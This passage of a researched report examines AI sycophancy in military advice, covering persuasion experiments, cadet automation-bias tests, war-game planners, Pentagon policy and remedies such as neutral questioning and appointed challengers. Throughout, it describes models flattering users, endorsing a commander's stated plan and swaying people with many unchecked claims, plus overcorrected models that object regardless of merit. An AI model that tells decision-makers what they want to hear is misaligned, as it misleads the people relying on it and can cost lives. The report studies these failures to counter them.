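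| Persuader | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose slightly, but the improvement could easily be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

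The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. The number of claims strongly predicted how far each group of persuaders moved people, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

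These results make GPT-4's heavy use of statistics more worrying, because they suggest that a large number of claims can persuade people who can't check each one. A commander's staff could check some of them, but perhaps not 37 before nightfall. Knowing the subject gave participants only limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with less prior knowledge and 5.4 points among those with more.

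In a fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Persuasion affected what people did with real money, though the stakes were tiny.

The effects on opinions had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about lasting beliefs than about decisions a commander must make within hours.

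Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show how strong its arguments can be when it has a side to argue, but not how often an ordinary adviser argues this way. The AI also argued for an assigned position, even to people who opposed it, instead of taking the user's side. People who already agreed with the position had less room to move toward it, so the table can't show how much more confident a sycophantic adviser would make a commander who already wants to cross.

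### Dissent when the AI sides with the leader

A commander also has colleagues who may object. In the survey of chief executives, those who more often sought advice from people who weren't friends, or who had different professional backgrounds, tended to change strategy more, which suggests that advice from outside a leader's usual circle may help. But executives who were flattered a lot heard as much bad news as anyone else, so colleagues' willingness to speak up is not enough if the leader discounts what they say.

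An AI that endorses the leader's plan could weaken dissent if the leader uses its answer to dismiss an objection, or if a colleague decides not to raise one. There is no direct evidence on either effect. In the Nvidia experiment, people consulted either colleagues or ChatGPT, and the BCG study followed consultants' conversations with GPT-4. Neither study put a leader, a dissenting colleague and an AI that backs the leader in the same discussion.

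Aviation has long had a similar problem with rank. A first officer who thinks the aircraft is too low may ask "Does that look a bit low to you?" when it would be safer to say "We're too low, climb." The captain can easily miss the warning in the question. An AI's endorsement of the commander's view could plausibly make juniors soften their warnings further, since they would have to contradict both the commander and a system that claims to be the best in the field. Some might instead find it easier to criticise the machine's reasoning than the commander's. Research on cockpit crews can't settle this, because no AI was supporting the captain's opinion in those cases.

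A hypothetical example shows how much silence could matter. Suppose three officers each judge plans correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they always speak freely, all three will approve a bad plan only 3% of the time. Now suppose that the AI has backed the commander, that each officer who disagrees keeps quiet half the time, and that the commander takes silence for approval. Each officer then appears to approve a bad plan with probability

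0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65,

and all three appear to approve it 27% of the time. If the commander started with a 60% chance of success and thought the officers were speaking freely, their unanimous approval would seem to raise it to 95%. The correct figure would be 77%.

An officer who does speak up may have trouble winning the argument. The engineer who doubts the ford has one or two relevant facts, while the adviser can produce dozens of claims in seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the engineer would be at a disadvantage in a written exchange. But they caution that their persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed, so the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience knows and trusts. They also didn't test face-to-face conversation. An engineer who is in the same room, and whom the commander has relied on for years, may be much harder to out-argue.

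Colleagues may spot flattery more easily than the person being flattered. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people readily recognise flattery aimed at someone else but are less cynical about flattery aimed at themselves. Colleagues may also think less of a leader who welcomes it. *Flattery can harm leaders’ reputations and their organization* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes seven studies in which people saw leaders who reward flattery as naive. Those studies concerned human flatterers. Also, an officer who thinks the commander is naive may not be any more willing to object.

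Even an officer who distrusts flattery could be misled by seeing only the adviser's recommendation. If the commander circulates the advice to cross without the message that prompted it, the staff can't see that the commander already favoured crossing. They may take the recommendation for an independent judgement and drop their own doubts. The commander then hears the same opinion repeated by both the machine and the officers.

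## Evidence from armed forces

Nobody has publicly traced a military decision to an AI adviser's flattery. News reports from 2026 include official warnings about sycophancy and accounts of officers planning operations with AI, but none describes a commander giving an order because a system agreed too readily. The evidence from armed forces consists of a few survey experiments, some observations from war games and a lot of reasoned argument.

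The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. To confirm a case, an investigator would need the commander's exact message and would have to put the same question to the same version of the model, leaving out the commander's opinion. Armed forces seldom publish such records, and the vendor may not know that the conversation took place. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the US military had used the company's tools to plan its raid into Venezuela in January 2026.

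### Cadets and wrong recommendations

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

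Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten scored rounds under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. In each round they gave a first answer. They then usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer, but in some rounds they learned that their team couldn't reach them and went on to the next round.

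The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was correct. They also varied whether they described the source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" ("high confidence") or as still being tested and trained ("low confidence"). The recommendations never included a confidence level for a particular aircraft.

The first two rows of the table cover only AI recommendations in the five easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed to find the right answer.

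| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer, high-confidence source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, low-confidence source | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI source | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human source | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as the public did, a statistically significant difference. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3% of these rounds and the public in 18.2%. These rates are about twice those for all rounds because they exclude the rounds in which the AI was right.

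The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues take it to mean that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the percentages for the cadets are shares of 516 rounds, which is close to the total of about 524 easy rounds with an AI recommendation that 236 cadets would have had. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI simply agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI counts as having rejected good advice, even though there was nothing to change. The true rate of rejection could be much lower than 44%.

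Describing the source as well tested nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, but made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, because a tested system usually deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim of quality that they couldn't check, and a vendor can make such a claim about any planner. The claim came from the researchers, as the accuracy figures did in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, so the result doesn't show how cadets would react to a system that praised itself.

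Neither group changed its answers significantly more often in response to the AI than to the human analyst. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

### Can training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training explains the cadets' results, although the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the results to it. They didn't train anyone themselves. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. For example, 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, and the cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become widespread.

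The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers and a good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more sceptical of its accuracy. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. The cadets' scepticism could reflect their education or three more years of seeing chatbots make mistakes.

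The task also leaves out most of what makes the river adviser dangerous. Participants got a one-line recommendation, with no conversation, reasons or praise. They had no plan of their own to defend and no troops whose lives depended on the answer. The recommendation didn't depend on what they had said first, so the AI agreed with them only by chance.

That last difference limits what the study shows about sycophancy. The cadets' reluctance to change their answers would protect them from an adviser that wrongly contradicts them, but not from one that wrongly agrees, because a commander who is about to make a mistake can then make it without changing their mind. Kahn and colleagues counted changed answers, so their results can't show whether agreement made anyone more confident in a wrong answer.

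Scepticism towards machines can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### War games with an AI planner

Observers at the US Army War College saw officers rely on a flawed plan from an AI system in a war game in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that one team asked Donovan, a planning system that ran on GPT-4o, for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

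The player appealed to the machine's approval after the team had already found the flaw, which comes close to using an AI's endorsement to dismiss a colleague's objection. The account doesn't suggest that Donovan was sycophantic, since the team asked for a plan instead of seeking approval for a plan of its own. An adviser that approved the leader's own plan would give the leader the same argument, and more reason to use it.

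In an exercise earlier that month, army strategists in training worked out how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Their papers never mentioned Taiwan, and the AI didn't raise it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. A simpler explanation is that the AI kept to the material it had, since the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either. An adviser that keeps to the user's framing could discuss when to cross a river without asking whether the ford still exists.

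Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Donovan also had weaknesses unrelated to sycophancy. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, which a planner would need to work out marching times or place a ford on a map.

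### Judging an adviser by conversation or by its record

Officers may be able to judge an AI's general competence by questioning it. In early 2026, three faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral examination, and all four passed. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, the unscripted dialogue revealed differences between the models that general-purpose tests had missed. But the examiners knew the subject and had no plan of their own at stake. A model that can defend its views before a panel might still give them up when a commander states a preference.

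A record of past accuracy also has limits. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability scores work reasonably well for systems that identify vehicles or describe current conditions, because someone can check the output. They help least when a system proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because a plan's outcome is a poor guide to its quality.

Pfaff also draws on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. In an invented example, one system gives bad advice in 20 cases out of 100, and an alert staff catches 15, so 5 get through. A better system gives bad advice in only 8, but the staff has relaxed and catches 2, so 6 get through. An AI adviser's truthful claim to be the best in its field could therefore do harm if it persuaded the staff to stop checking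 its advice.

### Warnings about digital yes-men

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines what sycophancy could do in systems that help armed forces select targets and plan operations. Kwik theorises that it does short-term harm by worsening users' cognitive biases and long-term harm by leading the organisation to trust the system too much. His employer, the Asser Institute, gives an example of the immediate danger in *[New publication] "Digital yes-men"* (2025). An officer asks about a military objective, and the system reports that no civilians are there, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

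Experiments on the public give mixed support to the short-term part of the argument. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but ordinary chatbots didn't push people further in the direction they already leaned in experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann.

An invented example shows how overtrust might spread through an organisation. Suppose 80% of one commander's plans succeed and the system endorses all of them. Headquarters sees that 80% of the endorsed plans worked and issues the system to a second commander, whose plans succeed half the time. The system endorses all of those too, so Headquarters expects 80% of them to succeed, but only half do, because the 80% success rate was due to the first commander and not the system. Nobody has tested this part of Kwik's argument, and testing it would require following units for months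 or years.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through practice, and that automation bias erodes it because commanders defer to AI instead of using their own judgement. They also fear that forces using the same AI models will lose the diversity of thought that lets people notice what the models miss.

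Kwik describes an adviser that defers to the commander, whereas Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe a commander who defers to the adviser. Both could happen in one headquarters. The adviser might agree with the commander about the crossing, where the commander has stated a view, and decide the order of march, where the commander has none. In each case only one of them has judged that part of the plan, although both appear to have done so.

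The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, issued a similar warning in June 2026, according to Liu's report, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. It called sycophancy a "severe threat" and argued that it is far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. The newspaper said sycophantic systems could confirm choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and it expected more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage as a result. Liu's report mentions no incident in which this had happened.

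Srivatsan (2026), a retired commander, argues in the journal of the United Service Institution of India that sycophancy amplifies a commander's bias, and that systems trained on existing doctrine make the problem worse. He thinks AI systems can easily generate surprising scenarios, but that headquarters organised for efficiency put those scenarios in annexes that decision-makers never read.

Writers in several countries therefore expect the same problem, but their agreement adds less confirmation than it may seem to, because they may all be reasoning from the same research on commercial models.

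### Do models yield more to experienced commanders?

According to a claim attributed to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the more experience and conviction a commander has and expresses, the more likely a model is to change its answer to match the commander's view. If this is true, sycophancy is worst for the people who make the most important decisions.

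The claim is attributed to a CSET report on how AI failures could cause escalation in a crisis. It doesn't appear in CSET's executive summary of that report or in its one-page version, *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage"*. Both discuss insecure, poorly trained and misapplied systems, and recommend involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. Neither presents an experiment on how a commander's experience affects a model's answers. Without such evidence, the claim should count as an assertion.

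It is plausible, but it combines the commander's conviction and experience, which could have different effects. Each matters only if the model's input reveals it. A commander who expresses conviction is stating an opinion, which is the usual trigger for sycophancy, whereas laboratory studies disagree about how much a user's claimed expertise changes the answer.

Some deference to experience would also be reasonable. Suppose an adviser and a veteran commander each judge plans correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. When they disagree about whether a plan will work, each is equally likely to be right, so the adviser should be only 50% confident in its own view. If it disagrees with a novice who is right 60% of the time, it should be 73% confident. An honest adviser would therefore express more doubt to the veteran. It would be sycophantic if it went further and told the veteran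 that the plan was excellent.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give a model the same military plans with the same stated opinion and vary only the commander's rank, experience and certainty. They would also need some plans on which the commander was right, to distinguish deference from reasonable updating.

### The case that the danger is overstated

The Council on Foreign Relations article *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) argues that some critics exaggerate the dangers of military AI because they test it under unrealistic conditions. Its main example is a group of studies in which off-the-shelf language models, used without adjustment, escalated unpredictably in simulated crises and often resorted to nuclear weapons. In the writers' own study, simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced escalation, and they expect much larger improvements from systems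 built for military use with added safety controls. They add that excessive caution gives an advantage to opponents who adopt useful technology sooner.

Much of this argument also applies to sycophancy, although the article doesn't discuss it. Most of the evidence on sycophantic models comes from commercial chatbots or small open models, and a planning system could behave differently. Instructions can help, as they did when Naveed and Fain told a model to put accuracy first.

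But an instruction can shift every answer in one direction without improving the model's judgement. This is roughly what happened when Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs. A planner told to be cautious might similarly advise waiting whether or not the crossing was sound. Recommending escalation less often is an improvement only if the model still recommends force when force is justified, so a test of the instruction would have to include such cases.

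More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes a system that isn't good enough from one that has learned the wrong objective. Greater capability helps the first, but may only make the second better at pursuing that objective. For example, an adviser that had learned to please could become better at finding arguments for the commander's plan. The evidence on current models is more encouraging, since Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models reversed their views less often.

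The Council on Foreign Relations article also criticises vendors for overselling their products and recommends that the US Defense Department build its own capacity to test them. Its reassurance applies to properly configured systems, but a commander can't tell from a reply how well the system was configured or tested.

### How far armed forces use such advisers

Many military decision-support systems are not chatbots and give few opportunities for flattery. Ukraine's Delta combines reports from battlefield sensors, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. The American Maven Smart System helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly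 received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

These systems are starting to include language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them, but in March 2026 Washington Technology reported that military planners were still using them, including in the Middle East. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The Dutch army is developing its own system, DefGPT, to help its personnel in wartime.

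DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the Pentagon has also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four technology companies. Small Wars Journal describes the temptation to use language models for routine writing, such as awards and evaluations. In planning, an article in War on the Rocks finds their value most obvious when a team is generating different ideas. Asking for several ways to cross a river gives a model less to agree with than asking whether tonight's plan is good.

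Little public information exists about how this use affects the officers involved. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of AI on its users. A former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason.

### The gap in US policy

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They think these systems have escaped scrutiny because officials assume that a human who makes the final decision is exercising independent judgement. In their view, the system has already shaped the choice by then. The adviser at the river never fires a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it.

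Their memo lists sycophancy among the ways such systems could fail. For example, a system might play down expected civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They base the list on experiments with advanced models, not on failures in the field. They recommend naming a person who is accountable for each engagement, reviewing every AI-generated target, and testing whether systems follow their operators' intent under realistic time pressure. Intent would be too narrow a standard for sycophancy, because a commander may intend to cross and the adviser is useful only if it will recommend against crossing.

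They also want the Pentagon to keep readable records of a model's reasoning. Those records would help an investigator reconstruct what a commander asked, but a model's written reasoning often doesn't show that the user's opinion swayed the answer. Rerunning the question without that opinion would be a more direct check, provided the Pentagon also kept the original prompt and access to the same version of the model.

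Current Pentagon policy favours speed. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a new board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a lack of standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, which would include advice on a plan. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised the Pentagon for halving its operational testing office, and argued that the commercial models under contract would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

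Thirty days may be enough to measure a new model's sycophancy on stored plans, since a staff can run each plan through it with and without the commander's opinion in an afternoon. But few headquarters make enough comparable decisions in thirty days to show whether the model's advice is any good in real operations.

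## Trials of remedies

Once a staff has measured how often its adviser changes its answer, it can change how the commander words the question, the choice of model or its instructions, what the screen displays, or the order in which people and the adviser give their opinions. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the question and the model, because they can do so without recruiting participants. Those tests can show that the replies improve, but not that commanders then make better decisions.

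### Asking instead of telling

The easiest remedy is to ask a question instead of stating a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They took 40 yes-or-no questions without a settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and had a language model rewrite each one in ten other forms. These included plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), both for and against the claim.

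GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all now have successors, answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two of these models graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five aspects of sycophancy, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum score of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other forms of prompt scored 24 percentage points higher, which is 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the whole scale. The median score across all conditions was 1, so a minority of very sycophantic replies probably accounts for much of the gap. Scores were higher for beliefs than for plain statements, and slightly higher still for convictions.

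At the river, "I am convinced that the force can cross tonight" would become "Can the force cross tonight?"

However, part of the gap may come from the grading. Someone who only asks a question expresses no view, so the reply has little to agree with. If an adviser recommended crossing in both cases, only its reply to the stated conviction would look like excessive agreement. The grades don't show how often the recommendation itself changed. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether asking makes advice more accurate. Dubois and colleagues caution that single replies to artificial prompts may not represent longer, real conversations.

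They then tested whether a model could do the rewriting for the user. The table compares three remedies with no remedy for inputs that were not already questions. In their statistical model, lowering the estimate by d multiplies the odds of scoring above any given level by e^(−d).

| Remedy | Estimate | Odds of a higher score, relative to no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1 |
| Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
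| Having the model restate the input as a question first | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Having a separate model restate it, so the answering model sees only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers build the restating step into their systems. The step takes little effort, but it can change the user's meaning. If the commander writes "I'm convinced we can cross, because the scouts found the current slack at six", a careless rewrite might remove the scouts' report along with the conviction.

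### Questions that still give the view away

Phrasing a request as a question doesn't help much if the user has just stated their choice. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models, including some released this autumn, 20 personal choices ranging from cat names to job offers, allowing only yes or no answers. Models agreed more often with "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?" The difference averaged 24 points and went in the same direction for 105 of the 106 models. (The match with Dubois and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, since the scales differ.) A commander who writes "I've decided to cross. Is that the better choice?" has therefore probably lost much of the benefit of asking.

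Even for neutral questions, the share of yes answers depended heavily on wording. It was 31% when the question named both options, 48% when it named only one, and 71% when the user asked "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh tested both options in every pair, so a model that always answered yes for exactly one of them would have a 50% share. A 71% share means that, on average, the models answered yes for both options at least 42% of the time. A commander who asks only "Should I cross tonight?" could get a yes from an adviser that would also have answered yes to waiting.

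A better question about crossing the river would be, "The options are to cross at the northern ford tonight, to cross there tomorrow, or to stay on this bank. Which is best, and what evidence would change the answer?" TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, an advice article for executives, similarly replaces the prompt "explain why divestment is correct" with a request to compare four options and state the evidence needed to choose between them.

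### Training and instructing the model

The commander may forget to ask neutrally, so it would be better if the model didn't need neutral wording to answer honestly. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models extra training on artificial examples. The models then repeated the user's answer less often on questions of opinion, and stopped endorsing sums that were plainly wrong. The training worked best when the researchers removed examples with claims the model couldn't judge. This limits the remedy at the river, where the adviser may not know the state of the ford.

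Instructions are easier to change than training. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped in Dubois and colleagues' tests. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first also helped, but it lowered users' ratings.

A single fix may not work on every kind of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had the open model Gemma-2 respond to 948 situations while playing characters who agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were often hard to tell apart, but the model's internal states distinguished the three motives perfectly. Adding the internal pattern for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of approval-seeking's effect on behaviour, compared with 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the patterns changed behaviour by less than 7%, apparently because the model represents the same tendency in several ways. A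 developer could therefore delete a pattern that produces flattery and still have a flattering model. But the experiments used one model, mostly while it was playing characters, and ordinary sycophancy may not divide so neatly by motive.

### Overcorrection

Training against sycophancy can also teach a model to resist a particular phrase without making it more independent. Parikh found that in five of six model families, the newest models, but not the oldest, were less likely to agree with a claim when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user added "right?" but 14 points more often when the user added "maybe?". GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" but 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled the matter.

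Testing with only "right?" would have made both models look cured or even contrarian. The results warrant some caution, because Parikh couldn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to answer, and the size of the effect of "right?" depended on how the neutral question was worded. But "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model under all three wordings.

A contrarian adviser would also do damage. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 plans are sound and an honest adviser judges 80% of plans correctly. Suppose training makes the adviser object half the time regardless of its own judgement, and answer honestly the rest of the time. It then warns against 72 plans, of which 36 are sound, so a plan it warns against has a 50% chance of success, compared with 27% for the honest adviser. A commander who obeyed every warning would give up 36 of the 60 sound plans, compared with 12 under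 the honest adviser. Tests of a remedy therefore need to include sound plans as well as bad ones.

### Separating the judgement from the wording

Users may have disliked Naveed and Fain's accurate chatbot partly for its manner, so an adviser that could disagree tactfully would help. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference, where the model changes its judgement to suit the user, from receptiveness, where it shows that it has considered the user's view but may still reject it.

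To measure deference, they gave models personal disputes from Reddit in two versions, one told by the person asking and one in the third person. The score is

P(more blame for the asker in the third-person version) + ½ · P(same blame in both).

A score of 0.5 means that the model shifts in the asker's favour as often as it shifts against. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. But when the researchers told Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means that shifts in the asker's favour outnumbered shifts against by 12 in every 100 cases. Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

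The researchers next had the models reach a judgement, then reword it without changing the conclusion. Both became much more receptive, but Sonnet 5 scored only 0.48 for deference and Gemini 0.50. So the order of judging and rewording matters, at least for these two models and this kind of advice.

An adviser at the river could first write: "Do not cross tonight. The current is above the safe limit." It could then reword this as: "Crossing tonight would gain surprise, and I can see why that matters. But the current is above the safe limit, so I recommend waiting." The staff should keep the first version, because rewording can change the verdict. This happened to about 2% of the human comments that Isley and colleagues had a model reword.

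In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. For replies written by models, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because these were already fairly receptive. Readers also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, but the experiment did not test this.

The study also found that common tests scored receptive rewrites as more sycophantic even though the verdict was the same. Dubois and colleagues graded for similar features, so some of the improvement they measured may be a loss of tact.

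### What developers ask of an adviser that disagrees

Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models include an example close to the commander's case. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and attempt the fix. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and regards excessive caution as a real drawback.

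In the river case, an adviser following the principle would state its doubt before the commander decides, then help plan the crossing as well as it can. The principle seems meant for situations where the commander, not the software, is responsible for the result. The coding example is less helpful on how hard the adviser should press when other people's lives are at stake, or whether it should repeat the warning when the river rises.

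OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) reviews an edition whose rules included "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". The Decoder reported that OpenAI didn't want its assistant to be "a sponge that doles out praise". That was before the company launched the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025, so publishing a principle clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI has since released to measure how well its models follow the document.

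### Replacing the boast with a record

The screen could show how the adviser's past recommendations turned out in similar cases, instead of calling it "the most accurate planning system in the field". It might read, "This version recommended 10 night crossings in flood. 7 succeeded." It has to include the number of cases because 7 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, while 70 in 100 narrow the range to about 60% to 79%.

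Experiments support parts of this idea. Explaining an accuracy figure as a frequency made people less likely to trust a machine that did no better than chance. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were better at judging answers when the model's wording matched its internal confidence, though the study didn't test a new display. Restyling the reply is no substitute, because a neutral tone and an AI label did little to weaken the effect of sycophancy.

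Someone other than the vendor should keep the record, because people also respond to figures that are wrong. The main drawback is that staff have to wait for enough outcomes, and start again when the vendor replaces the model.

### Keeping the leader's view out

The commander could write down a decision before consulting the adviser, as TechTarget recommends. Participants in several experiments, including Kahn and colleagues' cadets, did this, but only so that researchers could measure how much advice changed their answers. Those experiments had no comparison group that skipped the step, so they don't show that it protects anyone. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence moved toward the AI's even though they had recorded their own prediction first. With a written record, the commander can at least see afterwards that the decision changed.

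The note has to be hidden from the adviser, because models have repeatedly given different answers when the input included the user's opinion. The best remedy in Dubois and colleagues' tests removed the opinion before the input reached the answering model. Bo and colleagues' pilot tests, in which people asked for help without giving their own theory, also support withholding the opinion.

When the commander's opinion rests on information the adviser lacks, hiding the opinion can lose that information too. An aide can reduce this loss by passing on observations ("the scouts measured 1.2 metres at six o'clock") and withholding the conclusion ("so the ford is safe"). The aide also needs to use a new conversation with no stored profile of the commander, or the opinion may still reach the adviser.

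### Appointing a challenger

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan. A TechTarget article recommends two versions. One is an AI that builds the opposing case in a clean session, ideally with another model or another person writing the prompt. The other is a named colleague with access to the evidence and enough status to disagree without penalty. The article reports no trial of either.

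An appointed challenger objects to every plan, so the commander should not lose confidence in a plan just because the challenger objects, but should take into account the result of checking the objection. Suppose, with invented rates, that checking the challenger's objections turns up a serious fault in 10% of sound plans and 70% of bad ones. If the commander is initially 60% confident that a plan is sound, a confirmed fault should lower that to 18%, and a clean check should raise it to 82%.

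The experimental evidence is indirect and somewhat mixed. Judges did better with two opposed advisers than with one. But Rathje and colleagues' participants thought disagreeable chatbots were biased, and a commander might dismiss an AI challenger for the same reason. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people did better with random examples than with examples chosen to contradict their guess. This suggests asking a challenger for a fair sample of past night crossings, not just the disasters.

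Group members may challenge one another even when no one is appointed to dissent, as perhaps happened among the executives who discussed Nvidia's share price together. But none of those groups had a designated dissenter, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether staff would challenge a plan that their leader has already praised and their AI has agreed with.

### Training officers

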